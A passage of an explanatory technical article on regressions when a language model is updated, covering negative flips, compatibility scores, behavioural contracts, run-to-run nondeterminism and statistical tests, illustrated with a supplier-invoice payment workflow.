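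Mistakes can also be useful even if nobody has corrected for them. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that when one trained model feeds another, improving the first can make the second worse, even after engineers retrain the second on the new output. In one of their constructed cases, a model takes input from two others whose errors offset each other, and improving one of those two stops the errors from cancelling out.

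### Staff who know when to distrust a model

People adapt to a model's mistakes much as code does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to these people when the model improves. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead pass the object to a perfect checker and earn nothing.

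Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its verdict would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, and accept its verdict only on other objects. A player who did this perfectly would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the mistakes stayed in the same region, and for another they shrank to part of it, such as small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. The third group did worse than players would have done with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

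An update can cut the player's earnings by more than nine tenths even though it makes the AI more accurate. In the worst case, Marvin's new mistakes all fall outside the blue squares and the player sticks to the old rule. The player still accepts 80% of all verdicts, but that 80% now consists of 65% that are right and 15% that are wrong, which gives 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. If the update only removes mistakes and adds none, a player who notices nothing still earns 3.2 cents.

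Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user if, wherever the user trusts the old model and it is right, the new model is right too. When the developer doesn't know whom each user trusts on what, they propose a score that ignores trust:

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The researchers trained classifiers for three high-stakes predictions on 200 examples, then again on 5,000. Accuracy rose every time, but the new versions got only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct cases right, with the lowest figure for predicting deaths in hospital. Providers don't usually change a language model that drastically. In the game, errors also followed a simple rule and players got immediate feedback on every choice. Real staff may have learned less about their model, so an update may make less of their knowledge out of date.

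Still, a clerk can learn in a year which mistakes a model tends to make, and her work then depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. Suppose she knows that the model tends to overlook credits, so she checks the amount whenever an email mentions one and lets the rest through. If a new model reads credits correctly but sometimes picks the wrong sum from invoices in two currencies, it could make half as many mistakes and still send more wrong payments to the bank.

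### Asking people and reading code

The easiest way to find what a workflow depends on is to read the existing material (the prompt, the schema, the rule about new bank details) and talk to the people involved. Yang and colleagues drew their requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming about what might fail and from the errors of weaker models. They had a language model draft the lists and kept any requirement that at least one of three people thought important. Interviews work better when the interviewer asks about events rather than wishes. For example, asking the clerk "What did you last correct by hand?" is more useful than asking "What do you need from the model?"

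People rarely mention what has always worked. The clerk is unlikely to say that she needs most ordinary invoices to come back as "pay", because so far they have. Documents also include too much, because they keep instructions that no longer matter to anyone.

Logs and source code show what later steps read. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced this in 40 popular open-source agent programs, which call a model at 496 places in their code. They split the replies into 917 outputs and followed each to whatever used it. Of these outputs, 48% could affect which operation ran next or were run as code, and 71% went only to programs or other models, so no person would have seen that 71% before they took effect.

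One of the programs, STORM, researches a topic and writes an article about it. It first asks a model whether the topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code then checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. GPT-4 changed this sort of detail, such as the capital N, in 2023. STORM's developers would probably not have mentioned this dependence in an interview, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

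A trace of this kind shows that an output can reach a decision, but Weng and colleagues note that the output may not change the decision in any given run. For the supplier company, a log would show that the program reads the due date every time, but not whether an error of one day matters. Logs also leave out work that people do by hand. If someone pastes a weekly export into the finance department's spreadsheet, the log shows the export but not the forecast. A log that covers only November also omits year-end work.

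### Altering outputs on purpose

The most direct method is to apply the definition. The company keeps the email fixed, changes one thing in the record by hand, and passes the edited record to a copy of the payments program that can't move money. The test doesn't run the model, so chance variation in the model's answers can't affect the result. Weng and colleagues did much the same when they fed bad values to the real code of the programs they studied, to see whether any later step would stop those values.

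A wrong amount in Brandt's own record appears to have no effect, because the record is marked "hold". The company therefore needs a second email, identical except that Brandt isn't changing banks, for which the right answer is "pay". The table shows what might happen to each.

| Change | Email that should be paid | Email that should be held |
|---|---|---|
| Currency field before amount | No effect | No effect |
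| "Brandt Verpackung" as supplier | Program finds no bank account and stops | Clerk recognises the name |
| Amount of 4850.00 | Brandt receives 350 euros too much | Clerk may notice the credit |
| Due date one day later | Payment arrives a day late | Payment may be late once released |
| "Pay" and "hold" swapped | Clerk has one more email to read | 4,500 euros go to the old account |

The first row shows that the company can ignore the order of the fields. The last row shows that an error in one direction takes up a few minutes, while the same kind of error in the other direction could cost 4,500 euros.

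Changing one record at a time can't show whether a workflow depends on how often something happens. Suppose 200 emails arrive each day, the model holds 10% of them, and each held email takes the clerk three minutes, for a total of one hour. If an update raises the share to 30%, the work will take three hours, and she may start approving records without reading them. To detect this, the company has to change a whole day's records together.

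A backup check can also hide a dependence. If the program also compares each amount with the purchase order, a wrong amount will change nothing in the test, because the comparison catches it. Somebody may then conclude that amounts don't matter and later remove the comparison as unnecessary. The payments depend on the model and the comparison together, and the company would have to switch off the comparison in its test copy to see that. Weng and colleagues found 1,697 places where a program enforced less than its task required, and in 303 of them another check or validator stopped the bad value.

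People who correct the model's errors are the hardest backups to find. In the held email with the wrong amount, the clerk may open the original, see the credit, type 4,500 and release the payment. The payment is correct, so the test records no effect, and nobody learns that she does this eleven times a day. The company can find every value somebody changed by comparing the record the model produced with the record it finally paid, but this comparison misses a clerk who resolves the problem by phoning the supplier.

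Some harm also appears long after the test has finished. An afternoon with the test copy shows that the program would pay Brandt's old account, but Brandt doesn't complain until mid-December, and an overpayment might not be noticed until an auditor reconciles the accounts. The company can work backwards from last year's complaints, refunds and corrections, asking which field of which record could have caused each one. This finds only harms that have already happened, so someone who knows the business still needs to think of the others.

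### Writing a behavioural contract

The findings are most useful as a behavioural contract, a written list of the behaviours the workflow needs, each with a measurable threshold. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes one way to write it. Each rule has a permanent number, so a test written for rule 3 still refers to the same rule two years later. A rule specifies a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one exact answer, and it specifies when the model should decline to decide. The contract is also separate from the prompt, so developers can rewrite the prompt for a new model without changing the contract. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but has no controlled experiment showing that it prevents failures.

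Song distinguishes a failed lookup from a lookup that found nothing, and this distinction applies to the supplier emails. If an email attachment doesn't open, the model hasn't established that the supplier's bank details are unchanged, so the record should go to the clerk.

Four clauses of the company's contract might look like this:

| | Behaviour | Who relies on it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
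| R1 | If the sender asks for a delay, disputes a sum or announces new bank details, `action` is "hold". | Suppliers and the payments program | No "pay" in 2,000 runs |
| R2 | `amount` is the sum still owed after any credit, correct to the cent. | Payments program | At least 99.5% of records |
| R3 | If the due date is missing and can't be worked out, or an attachment doesn't open, `action` is "hold" and any unknown field is empty. | Payments program and clerk | At least 99% of records |
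| R4 | An ordinary invoice with nothing to query gets "pay". | Clerk | At most 5% come back as "hold" |

The figures are illustrative, and whether missing one should block an update is a separate decision. At this stage, the results must be countable. Anthropic's *Migrating from other models* makes the same point by replacing "safe outputs" with the requirement that a content filter flag fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs.

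The clauses have to be applied together. A model that answered "hold" to every email would satisfy R1 and fail only R4. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in programming. If a sorting program is only required to return a list as long as the one it received, a program that sorts in the wrong order will pass. Likewise, a clause that required only a positive number in the amount field would accept 4.5 euros.

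Such half-measures seem to be widespread. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent work out what each model call ought to guarantee, without seeing the code, and another extract what the code enforced. At 82% of the call sites, the program ran some check both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every expected guarantee. Human reviewers went through the expected guarantees, but a stricter or more lenient set would have given a different figure. In most of the shortfalls, the program checked the right property, but only for some values, conditions or paths through the code.

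The contract should leave out anything the company found it doesn't depend on, such as field order, so that an update can change it without setting off an alarm. It should also list the corrections in the company's code and prompt that exist because of a particular model. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* recommends recording the model version that prompted each rule and a date to retest the rule. Whoever installs the next model will then know to check whether the program should still add a day to Brandt's due date.

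## Cases that get worse while the average improves

Clause R2 of the company's contract requires the amount to be right in at least 99.5% of records, but it doesn't specify which records may be wrong. Two models can meet it while making their mistakes on different suppliers' invoices. If the company compares only the two percentages, it won't notice that the new model misreads invoices the old one read correctly.

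### Counting flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the company runs both models on the same 1,000 emails and checks each record against the correct one:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

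Accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on 1,000 cases, a net gain of 20. The new model gets 80 cases right that the old one got wrong (positive flips) and 60 wrong that the old one got right (negative flips), but the accuracies show only the difference between these counts. With the same accuracies, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 180 negative flips, since the new model makes 180 errors in total. Churn, the share of cases whose result changed in either direction, is 14% here but could have been anywhere from 2% to 38%.

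Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide the negative flips by all cases, which gives 60/1,000, or 6%, while others divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%. The second figure equals 100% minus the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues, which is 740/800, or 92.5%, in this example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that fall on cases the old model got right. That share was as high as 30% in its tests and would be 33% here.

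The first two definitions are easy to confuse, and the difference is large when the old model is often wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answered search queries and compared the grades with human ones. They write that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the correct grades given by GPT-4o Mini, but their accuracy figures imply that the 28.0% must be a share of all cases. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade for at most 60% of passages, so losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 20 to 22. The update therefore lost roughly half of the grades the old model had right.

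### How common flips are

The idea comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were new errors, replacing one network with the other would make 5.2% of images newly wrong without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with one of these still made 3% newly wrong. The researchers give the example of software that manages a photo collection, where each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward even if total mistakes fall.

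*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in BERT, an early language model. On four language tasks, 2.3% to 4.2% of cases went from right to wrong when only the random seed used in training changed. On one of these tasks, recognising duplicate questions, moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of cases went from right to wrong.

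In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the work to newer models and to tasks such as summarising. They gave Llama 1 and Llama 2 the same extra training for a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all cases were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. A slightly larger share flipped the other way, so about a fifth of all answers changed between right and wrong.

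Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks each of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), maths problems (GSM8K and MATH) and short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The table covers five of the updates. Sheng and Lu treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because it was such a large jump in ability. Each cell gives the negative flip rate as a percentage of the cases the old model got right, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

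| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3 (+2.1) | 41.5 (+4.5) | 2.6 (+3.1) | 5.2 (+7.5) | 12.0 (+1.2) | 13.5 (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1 (−0.6) | 29.4 (+1.1) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 20.0 (+23.6) | 19.8 (+6.1) | 10.1 (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3 (+1.8) | 30.2 (+1.3) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 55.2 (+1.8) | 23.3 (+13.0) | 14.0 (+9.4) |
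| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4 (+8.2) | 44.9 (+2.5) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 6.1 (+19.6) | 10.4 (+6.1) | 11.7 (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7 (+14.2) | 47.2 (+7.6) | 4.9 (+35.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) | 25.4 (+18.3) | 12.9 (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cells, but every one had negative flips, which are problems the old version solved and the new one failed. In the most extreme case, Mistral on MATH, the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved but still did slightly better overall.

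Some of these rates overstate what the models lost. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many flips would occur if a model simply guessed whenever it didn't know the answer. On questions with *k* options, the expected share of all cases is:

(1 − old accuracy) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

The first part estimates how often the old model was right by luck, and the second is how often the new one is wrong. On GPQA, which has four options, Qwen 2.5 scored 32.8% and Qwen 3 scored 37.3%. Multiplying the two parts gives about 63 negative flips in 448 questions from guessing alone, and Sheng and Lu counted 61. The 41.5% in the table may therefore reflect only luck. Lucky guesses are much less likely to explain the flips in maths and programming, although some of those may be chance variation between runs.

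Updates to current hosted models also cause flips. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, agreement with the human grades rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but 5.7% of all grades went from right to wrong. The minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made only 2.3% newly wrong. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips that follow when a developer replaces a search component rather than a model.

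### Why flips happen

A model that chooses between "pay" and "hold" in effect draws a boundary between two groups of emails. Training adjusts the boundary to get as many examples right as possible, but many different boundaries do this about equally well. Yan and colleagues explain that separate training runs can therefore produce models that have similar error rates but make mistakes on different cases. The emails closest to the boundary are the most likely to switch between "pay" and "hold".

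One measure of closeness is the margin, the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. In the earlier example, "hold" scored 3 and "pay" scored 1, so the margin was 2. A small change in the scores wouldn't reverse that decision, but it could reverse one with a margin of 0.1.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, show that training an image classifier on additional categories can shrink the margins of the categories it already knew. In one test, this caused new errors on 9.15% of the images from the old categories. A training method that protects the old margins reduced the figure to 6.09% without raising the overall error rate. Flips can also affect cases far from the boundary, because the model may learn to rely on a misleading feature. Language models don't usually learn from a fixed list of categories,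 so this explanation applies to them only loosely.

Training a model to improve particular skills can make it worse at others. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models on 12 benchmarks before and after such training. Training models to follow instructions or reason step by step improved their results in maths and logic but worsened them on questions about culture and general knowledge. The losses were mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally lost less, so the table of small models above may overstate the losses in large ones. Some of the losses came only from how the answers were formatted. For example, some models with extra training in programming gave a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside code.

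Whether a case flips can also depend on the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested one prompt that asked for a grade directly and another that had the model first check the passage against a list of questions. On the same passages, the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list. A company may therefore be able to fix some flips by rewriting its prompt.

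Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of old and new Gemini Flash models to find out what had gone wrong in individual cases. With the direct prompt, the most common diagnosis (31.3%) was that the new model had given one detail too much weight. With the list, the most common diagnosis was that the new model had been too strict (33.3%), and in another 18.3% of flips it reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 diagnoses by hand, so the percentages are rough.

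### Preventing and predicting flips

A developer who can train the new model can try to prevent flips. In *MUSCLE*, each model had an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter for the new base model, then trained it further for compatibility with the old model. During this further training, they pulled its probabilities towards those of the new model with the ordinary adapter when it predicted the next token of a training example correctly, and towards the old model's when it was wrong.

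For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10% of cases, a reduction of about 40%. It also raised accuracy to 79.53%, which accounts for part of the reduction, because a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to get an old case wrong. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing the flip rate by the rate to be expected if the two models' errors were unrelated:

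relative flip rate = negative flips as a share of all cases / (old accuracy × new error rate)

By this measure the rate fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of only about a fifth. The method also had little effect when the new model was much better than the old one. Flips on the same test fell by 5% from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 and rose slightly from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. A company that rents its model can't normally use this method, because it requires training the new model on the old one's probabilities.

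Another approach is to accept the flips and predict where they will occur, so that a clerk can check those cases. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. Some come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer, the gap between its two best options, or how widely its attention is spread over the prompt. Others compare the two versions on the same case, for example by measuring how much their token probabilities or internal representations of the text differ.

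The study used the new model's confidence as a baseline and tested whether adding another signal improved on it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH. On HumanEval it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the update. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped for three of the five updates on MATH and most often on programming, but no signal worked everywhere. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best one alone. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips.

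The old model's confidence predicted the flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but was close to guessing on HumanEval. A company can't rely on finding the flips by retesting only the cases where its old model had low confidence. All these scores assume that somebody knows which cases the old model got right, which is rarely true in live use. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro.

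Sheng and Lu propose sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, and they tried this with 10% of cases in three of their tests. Using signals that compared the two versions to pick the cases caught 27% to 31% of the negative flips, against about 10% for picking at random. But using the old model also brings back its mistakes. Overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, the last of which amounts to three programming problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

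Customers can't see most of these signals in a closed, hosted model, including its attention and internal representations, and they can't always get its token probabilities. The supplier company could instead send every email to both models for as long as the old one is available. Where the two records differ, at least one must be wrong, so a clerk who checked every difference would find all 140 flips in the example. She would miss any of the other 120 errors that both models made in the same way, and the company would have to pay for two models.

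### When a better average is enough

The company doesn't always need to care about the 60 records in every 1,000 that got worse. If every error does the same harm and people catch the same proportion of errors everywhere, the total harm depends only on the number of errors. The new model makes 180 errors instead of 200, so the harm falls by a tenth, whichever emails are involved. This would be roughly true if the company used the model only to count how many emails concern each product. It would also be true for a new customer who had never used the old model.

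If the company rejected every update that causes negative flips, it would keep the 80 errors that the new model corrects. If it had already switched, going back would correct 60 records and make 80 wrong again. In tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, while moving back would have done the same to 21.8%.

The average is misleading when errors have different costs, as a wrong "hold" and a wrong "pay" do. If all 80 positive flips are invoices that the old model held unnecessarily, and each took the clerk three minutes, the update saves four hours. A single negative flip on an email like Brandt's could cost more than those four hours are worth.

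A better average can also mislead when the clerk has learned to catch the old model's usual errors. Suppose she catches 90% of the old model's 200 errors, leaving 20. After the update, she still catches 90% of the 120 remaining old errors, leaving 12. The 60 new errors are in places she has never had to check, and she catches only 10% of them, leaving 54. Uncaught errors rise from 20 to 66, although the model makes fewer errors in total. She would have to catch 87% of the new errors to keep the number uncaught at 20. She will probably learn the new pattern eventually, but payments with uncaught errors will have gone out by then.

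Even the 120 cases that both models get wrong may need attention. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that replacing one wrong answer with another can matter, because users may have learned to cope with the first. For example, a clerk who always notices an incorrect invoice amount of 4.5 euros could easily miss an incorrect amount of 4,850 euros.

Negative flips can also cluster in one kind of case. Xie and colleagues tested whether BERT could tell whether two sentences meant the same thing, using 500 artificial examples for each of ten language skills. When an adjective was replaced by a synonym, the old model made no mistakes, but a larger version got 42.3% of the pairs wrong. The larger version also got 90.0% wrong in one test of active and passive sentences. On the two standard data sets for this task, negative flips made up only 2.8% and 5.9% of cases.

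The same could happen with the supplier emails. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 use German number formats, the old model read 90 of those correctly, and all 60 negative flips are among those 90. If the positive flips are all elsewhere, accuracy on the German emails falls from 90% to 30%, while accuracy on the rest rises from 79% to 88%. Overall accuracy is still 82%. Paying French suppliers more reliably doesn't help Brandt. Harmon and colleagues similarly argue that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

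A good average that weighted each error by how much harm it does and its chance of going unnoticed would deal with most of these examples, but the company doesn't know the weights until somebody has looked at the errors. At three minutes each, the clerk could read all 60 negative flips in three hours and mark any that break R1, the rule about delays, disputes and new bank details. Xie and colleagues suggest that users also supply their own set of high-stakes cases for comparing versions, although they didn't test one. The company could start with every email from the past year in which a supplier announced a new bank account.

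## Telling a real change from random variation

Random variation, rather than the update, may explain some of the 60 emails that got worse. The company ran each model once per email, and the same model can answer "hold" on one run and "pay" on the next. Suppose the company runs one model twice on 1,000 emails and treats the two runs as the old and new versions. If the model reads each email correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it gets an email right on the first run and wrong on the second is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. About 48 emails will look like negative flips and about as many like positive flips, although the model hasn't changed.

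### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Sampling is the obvious cause of variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero should make every run identical, because the software then always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Runs often still differ because computers round numbers during the calculation.

A model computes with numbers that have a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model does a vast number of such additions for each token, in an order that depends on the chips and on how the software divides the work.

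*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation in hosted models to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so Brandt's email may get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that the order depends on how the chip schedules its parallel calculations. Thinking Machines replies that a given batch produces the same result every time and that the variation comes from changes in the batch, but a customer can't control either the batch or the scheduling.

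To measure the effect, the company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This software was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

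Results can also vary with the chips and number format used. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in a common 16-bit format, and zero in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits. Each of those problems is worth over three points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

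Different text doesn't always mean a different result. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the 16-bit format, and 49% to 100% of the outputs changed, depending on the model and task. On a programming test, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical text for only 26% of problems, yet the pass-or-fail result was the same for 98%. But on school maths problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

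The outputs usually diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A tiny rounding difference can reverse that order, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text. So rounding, like an update, is most likely to change the results for borderline emails.

Greedy decoding isn't available on models that no longer let customers set the temperature, and a request for it may not return an error. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

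The practical response is to measure the noise before testing the update. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature zero with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Changing the chips or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The supplier company could run its old model twice on the same 1,000 emails. If those runs disagree on 100 emails, most of the 140 disagreements between the old and new models may be noise. The company has to do these runs before the provider retires the old model. It would need the same baseline to test whether a provider had swapped a model without notice.

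### Testing 60 losses against 80 gains

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of paired comparison in 1947. It ignores the emails that both models got right or both got wrong, because they don't favour either model. If the models are equally accurate, each of the 140 remaining emails is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is:

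(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (60 − 80)² / 140 ≈ 2.9

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, which means that if the models were equally accurate on emails like these, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 80 would occur about 9% of the time. The difference is not significant by the usual convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05. The company has weak evidence that the new model is more accurate and none that it is less accurate.

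McNemar's test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains. With 400 of each, the statistic would be zero. The p-value therefore doesn't show that the 60 losses are imaginary or harmless, and it isn't the chance that the models are equally good either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a real case in which a compressed model lost 17.17% of the answers on a benchmark and gained the same percentage. McNemar's test correctly gave a p-value of 1, although about a third of the results had changed.

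Testing both models on the same emails (pairing) makes the comparison more sensitive, because an easy or difficult set tends to shift both scores in the same direction. With pairing, the standard error of the two-point gain (its typical chance variation) is 1.18 points. It would have been 1.75 points if the company had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 emails.

The calculation also assumes that the emails are independent. If all 60 losses are invoices with German number formats, they are closer to one fault counted 60 times, so the p-value means little. The company should look at what the losses have in common before it calculates anything.

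### How small a drop a test can detect

Kübler and colleagues adapted McNemar's test for engineers who need to know whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. Their version tests only whether there are more losses than chance would explain. It calculates the exact probability of seeing at least the observed number of losses if each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For 60 losses out of 140 changes, that probability is about 96%, so there is no sign of a decline.

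They tried the method on Llama and Mistral models with up to 25,282 test questions. It flagged none of the four changes that should have been harmless, including the plain rerun, but it flagged several compressed versions, which store numbers with fewer digits. In one compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 8.7% of results flipped and accuracy stayed the same, while in another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The researchers conclude that flips alone are a poor sign of damage. That is reasonable for someone who cares about average accuracy, but a company for which some errors matter more than others still needs to examine the results that flipped.

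They also say that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%. Their evidence is that a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.29 percentage points lower on about 20,000 questions when it stored some working values in 8 bits. The main p-value was 0.025, but this was one of 17 comparisons, and they flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which allows a false alarm rate of up to 15%. A real drop is still plausible, because the same setting clearly harmed the smaller Llama.

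Even so, the test would often miss a drop of this size. In the researchers' approximation, the chance of detecting a true drop *d* among *N* cases is:

1 − Φ(1.645 − *d* × √(*N* / churn))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With 20,282 questions and churn of 4.2%, the test has about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3 points. With the supplier company's 1,000 emails and churn of 14%, the chance of detecting the same drop is 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. To raise that chance to 80%, the company would need about 96,000 emails, more than a year's worth at 200 a day.

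### Running each case several times

A company that can't collect more emails can run each one more often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having tested one set of questions and not another. For a comparison of two models on *N* questions with *K* runs each:

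standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*)

More runs reduce only the prediction noise. Wang found that this is usually larger than the data noise in paired comparisons, so the first few repeats help a lot. If the prediction variance is four times the data variance, going from one run to four cuts the standard error by 37%, but no number of runs can cut it by more than 55%. On a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or repeats, but by only 2 to 4 points with both.

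How much data noise matters depends on what the company wants to know. Running Brandt's email through the model fifty times gives a good estimate of how the model handles that email, but no information about how it handles an email from a supplier who writes in Polish.

Repeats can also show which individual cases have changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Cacioli then applied the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's own imprecision:

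RCI = (*p₂* − *p₁*) / √(*SEM₁*² + *SEM₂*²), where *SEM* = *SD* × √(1 − *r*)

For each question, *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of correct answers from the old and new models. *SD* is the spread of those shares across the questions, and *r* measures how closely five of a model's runs agree with the other five. *SEM*, the standard error of measurement, is therefore small when repeated runs agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, the index's denominator was 0.085, so a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers in ten runs to count as a reliable change.

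By this measure, results changed on 21% of the questions between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions, although overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. The newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen at law.

These percentages are rough, because the index applies the same threshold to every question. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, its number of correct answers will differ by two or more between two sets of ten runs about 50% of the time. But many of the changes were too large for chance to explain. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. On a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone would produce a shift of five or more in only about 4% of comparisons.

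Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, 306 questions improved and 254 deteriorated, while the shuffled counts were at or below 299 in 95% of shuffles, so only the improvements exceeded the chance level. However, 299 is the limit you would get by randomly labelling each of the 560 changed questions as improved or deteriorated. The check therefore seems to test whether one direction predominates, not whether the changes are real, and it doesn't establish that the deteriorations were noise. The Llama result is harder to interpret, because the paper's churn figure implies 426 changed questions while its comparison with chance lists 591.

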